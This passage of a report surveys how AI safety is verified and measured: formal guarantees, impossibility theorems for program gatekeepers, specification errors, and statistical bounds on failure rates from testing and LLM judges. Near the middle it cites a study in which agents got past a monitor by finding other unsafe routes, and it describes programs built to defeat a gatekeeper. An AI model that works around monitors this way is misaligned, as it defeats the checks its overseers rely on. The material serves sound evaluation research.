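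Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in this model. Suppose someone has proved that, according to the world model, a system stays safe for n steps. Suppose also that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in a million. The value of ε has to come from observation or expert judgement because the proof can't supply it.

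A model based only on the laws of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The model would also have to cover computer hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips that ran them.

### Size and cost

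In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used program-testing library Hypothesis, argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This is still true for properties of a whole model. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was far smaller, and BEAVER covers only short answers to one prompt at a time.

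A proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers still holds if its margin is larger than any possible rounding error. Hatfield-Dodds therefore went too far in also calling the conclusions of such proofs completely irrelevant.

Formal specifications also take a lot of expert time. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 short programming exercises. That time did not include proving any of the programs correct.

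The effort that proofs require is probably the obstacle that AI will reduce most. Coding agents already help build verifiers, and language models increasingly write proofs. But even when proofs are easier to produce, a developer still has to determine what a correct medical answer is, or whether a world model is accurate.

### Rice's theorem, premise by premise

There is also an argument that verifying AI systems is impossible in principle, however cheap proofs become. It rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which has four premises:

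1. The property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, and not how its text looks.
2. Some programs have the property and others don't.
3. The programs are written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory.
4. The verifier must give the correct answer, in a finite time, for every program in the language.

Rice proved that no such verifier exists. If a verifier could always tell whether a program deletes a file, it could also be used to find out whether any program M that deletes nothing ever stops. Someone could write a new program that runs M and deletes a file if M stops, then check the new program with the verifier. But Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can determine whether every program stops. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does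 the opposite of what it predicts.

The theorem is correct, but many AI systems do not satisfy the third premise. An image classifier performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all. This is infeasible in practice because there are far too many inputs, but the problem is still decidable. The same is true of a language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and answers. An agent that writes programs and runs them without a time limit is much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

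The fourth premise is usually the weakest when someone applies Rice's theorem to a particular product. A developer needs a proof about one system, not a method that works for every program, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. Engineers can design a system to make the proof easier. For example, if every loop in a program counts down from a known number, it is easy to prove that the program stops.

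In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

### Two recent impossibility theorems

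Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The programs are deterministic, can express any computation and have no time limit. The gatekeeper knows the rules and can take as long as it needs. Every decision to allow or forbid a program must rest on a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no gatekeeper can correctly certify every program as allowed or forbidden. If the rule is never to perform a certain operation, running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no system of certificates covers all the safe programs. No system of certificates covers either all the compliant programs or all the violating ones when the rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or when the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer.

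For the first rule, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper cannot certify. The program searches all possible certificates for one that shows the program is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the gatekeeper's certificates are sound, no such certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and does nothing forbidden, so it is safe, but the gatekeeper can never certify it. The program's code is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's certificate checker.

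A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then, if there is time left, do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program of any length. An AI agent would not write random instructions, so these figures are not estimates for real agents.

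A checker that admits only programs it can prove safe can be useful even if it rejects some safe ones. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system checks extensions this way. But the system is less reliable for users whose harmless programs are rejected, because they don't get the service.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

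- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The main example is the task of deciding whether a program always stops. The proof uses a special program, built from the AI system's code, that takes as input a program P and a record of the system's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the special program runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise, it stops immediately.

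If the system is accurate, the special program always stops, because it runs P only after a correct verdict that P stops. But the system can never give the verdict that the special program stops. If it did, the special program, given its own code and the record of that verdict, would have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust the system can conclude from this reasoning that the special program stops, so they can solve a problem that the system can't.

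The humans have proved their solution only if the system they trust is in fact accurate. The definition of human-level reasoning is also far stricter than the usual one, since a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. A system could solve every verification problem that engineers meet in practice and still not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and they acknowledge that it concerns the worst case.

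Neither theorem gives a system's failure rate. Both depend on programs written to defeat one particular system, and ordinary users would almost never submit them. The theorems matter more for security, because an attacker might write such a program.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't give enough confidence in powerful AI systems. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup system if observations stop matching the world model.

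Andrew Dickson objects that any such guarantee covers only a simplified representation of the world. Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Its guarantee meant that the onboard software would run as designed, but did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, so the method has only moved the problem. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

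*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that uses this limit is valid for every temperature below it. The co-author also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat some human players. This shows that a rough model can be useful, but the co-author concedes that the approximation had no certified error bound, so it is not an example of a guarantee.

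Dickson also accused the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of 0%, and said rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. According to the reply, these are not the only options. A verifier might prove, for instance, that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. The original proposal had already allowed such bounds, and even estimates of a bound that become more accurate with more computation.

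So it is unfair to accuse the proposal, as written, of promising certainty. But the 1% comes from probabilities in the world model, and if engineers estimated those from past data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the data. Such a guarantee is partly a proof and partly a statistical estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This helps auditors, who can examine a written assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption true.

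The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring these machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests a narrower test for viruses, which would check whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. The test would be deliberately cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This goal is more realistic, but it covers much less than "safe for humans" and still needs a trustworthy model of how proteins interact.

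There is little disagreement about chatbots. The reply accepts that natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis. On that view, no one should expect a proof that the medical model's answers are safe.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme based on the proposal since 2024. Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the programme had dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

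In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, the current director, Ammann, reports that £18 million has been moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. International agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

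This narrower aim has a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, attackers failed to break formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those components were conventional software. The people running Ammann's programme also hope to cover physical systems that contain neural networks, but their first target is software that AI can help to write and prove correct.

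### Checking each output

An AI system that writes verified software doesn't need to be verified itself, and neither does one that writes mathematical proofs. A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it thoroughly. If the checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the author was a careful mathematician, an unreliable language model or someone trying to cheat.

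A program can also come with a proof that it meets its specification, an arrangement known as proof-carrying code. Its author has to find the proof, and the user only has to check it, which is usually much easier. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether every program meets its specification. It approves only programs that come with a valid proof.

Delivering only programs with valid proofs changes how the system fails. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for programs and delivers 900 with valid proofs. If the checker is sound and the specifications are right, all 900 are correct. The other 100 requests produce no program, so the probability of failure on demand is still about 10%. These failures are less dangerous because they are visible, but someone still has to count them to find out how reliable the service is.

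The specification has to be right as well. One of the exercises that Yang and colleagues used asks for a program that sorts the items at every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leaves the others in place. For the list 5, 1, 2, 3, the correct result is 3, 1, 2, 5. A specification that only requires the items at every third position to be in ascending order and the others to be unchanged would also allow the result 0, 1, 2, 0. It must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without this condition, a proof assistant would accept a valid proof for a program that returns such wrong results.

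Yang and colleagues tested how well six language models write specifications for the 164 exercises. Each model received a description of the task and a working program. To pass, its specification had to compile in Rocq, provably accept every correct example (about 756 per exercise on average), and not provably accept any of ten wrong examples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 successful specifications (28%). GPT-5 reached 15%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 1%.

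These scores probably understate the models' ability, because even a correct specification could fail if Gemini, which wrote the proofs, couldn't find a proof for it. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemini the experts' own specifications, it succeeded in only 50 of the 164 cases at proving that the specification accepts all the correct examples. Of Gemini's 118 unsuccessful specifications, 36 didn't compile, and the other 82 may be right or wrong. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

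A specification that compiles but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous than one that doesn't compile, because the proof assistant gives no warning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents and found that such specifications are common. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

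People therefore still have to review the specifications, which Ammann expects to become the main thing they need to check as AI takes over the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to help with this review by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different verdicts, so that a person can decide which is right. For the sorting exercise, the result 0, 1, 2, 0 would be such a case.

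Even a correct specification covers only what its author included. The specifications in the study by Yang and colleagues describe how a program's output must relate to its input and leave out crashes and memory use, so a program could meet one of them and still be unusable.

An agent's long tasks are harder to check because actions that are each permitted can together lead to a bad result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this result, and the figure could be very different for other agents. The study still shows why a developer who checks single actions also needs to measure how often whole tasks succeed.

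## Estimating a failure rate by counting failures

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to count failures in a random sample of demands from the operational profile. This assumes that the system doesn't change during testing and that the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. Each test then fails with probability p, the probability of failure on demand. As Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), the accuracy of an image classifier on a test set is an estimate of this kind, so a claim of high reliability needs a large test set.

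### When no test fails

Suppose a company runs n tests and none of them fails. The estimated failure rate is zero, but a system that sometimes fails can easily get through a short test. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

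n ≈ 3/p

Under the exact formula, claiming a failure rate "below 1%" with 95% confidence requires 299 tests without a failure, and claiming "below 0.1%" requires 2,995. If the true rate is 1% or more, at most 5% of companies that run 299 tests will see no failures and wrongly claim a rate below 1%.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand demands requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor, but the test demands were not a representative sample of real ones. The experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a claim of one in a thousand, although the original requirement was one in ten thousand.

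The same calculation applies to safety benchmarks for language models, such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no harmful answers on 520 prompts has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean result, and one with a true rate of 0.05% would have a 77% chance, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two rates.

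Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

### When some tests fail

The exact binomial method, also known as the Clopper–Pearson method, extends the bound to tests with k failures. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

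Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. A failure does not rule out a claim, but the tester then needs a larger sample.

| Failures seen | Tests needed for "below 1%" | Tests needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

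In the billing example, the estimate was 1.8%, but the company could not claim a failure rate of at most 2.5% because the upper bound was 2.9%. If a larger test finds 27 serious failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate is still 1.8%, but the upper bound falls just below 2.5%, so the company can make its claim.

The method also gives two-sided intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 mentions a test in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. From these figures, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

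But this rate is per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 responses in all, and counted the prompts that produced at least one harmful response. Users receive single responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

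### Error bars from the normal approximation

Published error bars for language models usually come from a quicker formula. If a share q of n tests fail, the 95% interval is

q ± 1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/n)

This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests with many questions. At the time, most developers published scores without error bars.

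*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the formula is unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Its most obvious fault appears when no test fails, because q is then 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which seems to show that the system never fails. With two failures in 100 tests, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For the four cases in 328 prompts, it runs from 0.03% to 2.41%, with an upper limit well below the exact one.

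Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse for reliable systems. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 demands has a 37% chance of producing no failures, and the interval then misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

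Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is another approximation, or a Bayesian interval. They find the exact method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary on average. For a safety claim, however, caution has some value. After 299 failure-free tests, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.90%, compared with 1% for the exact method, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.95% would pass all 299 tests slightly more than 5% of the time.

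### Adding prior beliefs

Bayesian methods give the probability that a particular system fails on fewer than 1% of demands, which a confidence bound does not. They require the assessor to state a prior, which is a probability distribution for p before the test.

The Beta distribution makes the calculation easy because a Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n tests. With a = b = 1, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, and the density after n failure-free tests is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% probability that p is below 1% takes 298 such tests, almost the same number as before.

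The assessor can also ask how likely the next m demands are to be free of failures. The answer is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over the possible values of p:

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

When m = n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. A system that has passed 2,995 tests therefore has only about an even chance of getting through another 2,995 demands without failure. The chance stays at or above 95% only for the next 157 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same result for systems that run continuously, which have a 50:50 chance of following any period without failure with another of the same length.

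Before any test, the uniform prior implies a 99% probability that the system fails on more than 1% of demands, so it is not neutral. Another assessor might know of similar systems that fail about once in 10,000 demands and choose Beta(1, 9,999), which has a mean of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 failure-free tests, this assessor would put the chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands at 92%, while an assessor using the uniform prior would put it at 50%. But the assessor with the Beta(1, 9,999) prior would have said 91% before any testing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who draws a very strong conclusion from a short test must have believed most of it already, and needs scientific grounds for that belief.

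### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can support, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies the method to the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failing.

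The method works well when someone has grounds for believing that software is free of faults. Let P₀ be the probability of this, as in Bertolino and Strigini's formula for a fleet of cars, and suppose the assessor knows nothing about the failure rate if there are faults. After n failure-free demands, the worst-case chance of another n is the lowest possible value of

(P₀ + (1 − P₀)x²) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)x)

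where x is the chance that faulty software gets through n demands. If x is very small, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the faults. If x is close to 1, the faults will probably not show up in the next n demands either. The worst case lies in between. For P₀ = 90% it gives a 97% chance of success, and for P₀ = 50% it gives 83%, whatever the value of n. Both are far better than the 50% from the uniform prior.

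Hardly anyone could defend a high P₀ for a large language model, so an assessor would have to start from a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that p is below 0.001. Failure-free tests can't raise the worst-case confidence in that bound, because the other 10% of the probability may lie just above 0.001, where a run without failures is almost as likely as at 0.001 itself. But they can support a looser bound. After 3,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case confidence that p is at most 0.002 is about 99.5%.

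The most pessimistic prior depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in a bound will give an answer that is too optimistic.

### Tests that resemble each other

If ten test conversations are rewordings of one billing dispute, the model will probably handle most of them well or most of them badly. Statisticians measure the effect with the correlation r between results in the same group. When groups have m members, n responses carry about as much information as

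n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 2,000 responses in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 2,000/5.5, or about 364. With no correlation it would be 2,000, and with perfect correlation it would be 200, one for each group.

The correlation varies enormously between real tests:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 2,400 responses in groups of 20. The correlation was 0.258, so they were worth 407 independent responses.
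- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation was about 0.9, which left the equivalent of about 130 independent questions. The margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same project.

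Qiu also measured the effect of ignoring the groups. A small mathematics model answered school problems generated from templates. Its score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of 100 problems when each problem came from its own template, and by 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals were about as wide as in the first, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

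Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test itself. On one reading test they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. But the method needs enough groups, since results from one software project can't be used to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from other questions or from earlier systems' results and widens the interval accordingly. For simple success rates, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few groups.

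Kaur warns against using the effective number of tests in the exact binomial method. That number comes from a formula for the variance of an average, while the exact method needs a whole number of independent tests. The error can be large. If none of the 2,000 grouped responses fails, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.15%, and replacing 2,000 by 364 gives 0.82%. A beta-binomial model, in which each group's failure rate is drawn from a Beta distribution, gives about 0.51% for the same correlation. This bound depends on the shape of that distribution, but the model at least describes the chance of seeing no failures.

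An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one attack with a hundred steps. Kaur counts this as a single trial and would require the next one to start fresh, with a different person or random seed.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose that a second language model serves as the oracle. This judge detects a share s of the real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of the good answers. Then

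reported failure rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If 1% of answers are failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the good answers, the reported rate is 0.9% + 2.97% = 3.87%. The judge is right about almost 97% of answers, yet the reported rate is nearly four times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are fine. When failures are rare, good answers outnumber them so heavily that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

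Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It solves the equation for p:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is 0.87/87, which gives back 1%. In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample.

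Estimating a low failure rate requires a large calibration set, because a small error in f changes the estimate substantially. If the tester thinks f is 2.5% when it is really 3%, the corrected estimate is 1.6%, and if the tester thinks it is 3.5%, the estimate is 0.4%. Measuring f to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 good answers graded by people. It may be less work for people to check only the answers that the judge flags, which number fewer than 400 out of 10,000 in the example. Checking these removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the upper bound on the failure rate must still account for failures the judge doesn't catch. If the judge catches 90% of failures and flags none in 299 tests, the upper bound is 1.1% instead of 1%.

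The correction also depends on the quality of the judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), calibration errors matter more as s and f get closer. Using one calibration set for two models can also make one of them look better than it is, if the judge makes different mistakes on their answers. Asking the same judge several times only partly solves these problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts on one answer as correlated, so ten verdicts carry less information than ten independent ones.

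### Stopping at a good moment, and testing again after repairs

The confidence bound also assumes that the tester decided in advance when to stop. Suppose that a company needs 299 failure-free tests, and its system really fails on 1% of demands. The system has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If the company discards each unsuccessful run and starts again, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. A report that mentions only the last run would look the same as one from a company that passed on its first attempt.

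A milder version is easy to commit by accident. A tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure, looks up the number of tests needed with one failure, and continues to 473. Each number is correct for a test whose length was fixed in advance. But the tester has had two chances to pass, so a system with a 1% failure rate passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor therefore needs the original test plan and a record of every run, including abandoned ones. Kaur recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they test.

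After a failure, developers usually change the system and run the tests again. Passing the same 299 tests is then weak evidence of how the system will handle new demands, because the developers knew the tests when they made the repair. New tests solve this problem, but the earlier results still describe the old version. Littlewood points out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the tests run since the last change.

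Starting from zero after every small update may be too strict. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews some recent work on self-driving cars that uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry over evidence from before a change. This works only if the assessor can justify an assumption about the change, for example that it improved the software.

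### One failure in a billion hours

For systems that run continuously, the zero-failure bound uses hours instead of demands. Aircraft flight control is often required to have less than one failure per billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running at once. The software could not be changed during that time.

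Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing can't establish such claims. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Littlewood and Strigini use the Bayesian result that an assessor with no prior knowledge must already have seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. They also explain why the requirement is not absurdly strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

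Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that can be tested much faster than it receives inputs in use. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough on average to reach the first failure. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at normal speed saves no time. Many uses of language models are closer to the exception, because a company can run thousands of simulated billing conversations in parallel. To support its claim of 2.5%, the company needs only about 120 of them if none fails.

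### Ways around the limit

Reliability growth models use data from failures that developers have already repaired. The time between failures grows as developers find and remove faults, and the models extrapolate this trend. They can give good predictions at modest levels of reliability, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 repairs and 1,054 seconds after 130. This 3.6-fold improvement took almost 12 times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

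Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. For one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed faults. According to the model, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Even then, the prediction would assume that the final repair had introduced no new fault.

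Using redundant versions of a program seems more promising. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could check each version's failure rate and use those rates to calculate how often versions fail together.

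John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The second reason applies equally to image classifiers that receive the same blurred photograph. A later analysis of the same experiment still found that a vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. Redundancy helps, but calculating how much requires measuring the joint failures, which for an extremely reliable system takes as long as testing the whole system.

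An assessor could also rely on the track record of the method used to develop the software. If the method has produced n systems, all successful, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new system misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, since the new project may differ from the old ones. It is also hard to know whether the ten earlier systems were successes, if success means less than one failure in a billion hours.

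Littlewood later described a more useful arrangement, in which a complex main system has a very simple backup and an accident requires both to fail. Suppose that tests support a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the main system, and that a proof supports a 99% chance that the backup has no faults. The assessor assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail is then 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This calculation also assumes that faults in the backup are independent of failures in the main system, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently.

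### Later replies

Readers often cite the 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set one. The limit depends on the system and on how many tests its developers can run. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible by 2011, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the oracle were correct. After a billion simulated demands without failure, the probability of an undetected error in the oracle may be higher than the failure rate being estimated.

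Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to software failure rates altogether. A program can store information from earlier runs, so its chance of failure may not stay constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

The example shows that a long record without failures doesn't prove software correct. It is consistent with the zero-failure bound, which supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, because a program that fails once every four years meets that claim. A more serious problem is that every copy would fail on the same day, so a company with 1,000 copies would have 1,000 failures at once. Daniels and Tudor also note that running a million copies for one hour each gives no evidence about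 the second hour. This matters for AI agents, which may work on a single task for much longer than their developers typically test them.

Aviation authorities have long dealt with the problem by requiring good development practices rather than a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities. They regret that in twenty years the industry had collected so little evidence on how well its practices work.

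Staged deployment is a practical compromise when a system can't be tested for long enough before release. One version for self-driving cars is called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with limited use and calculates a conservative estimate of the chance that no failure will occur over a short period ahead. As the cars run longer without failure, the company can justify wider use. This limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, but early users still bear a risk that testing has not ruled out.

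## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

A language model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a million will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day if it receives a billion requests a day. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show by counting that the rate is below one in a million. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, which would require about 100 million tests.

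Several methods need far fewer samples but make extra assumptions. In the sum that gives the probability of failure on demand, a term P(x) · F(x) can be small because users rarely send the request x or because the model rarely fails on it. Most of the methods estimate only one of these factors, and they differ in which one.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failing answer y then counts with the weight

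w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is its probability under the model being tested and q(y) its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of all answers drawn.

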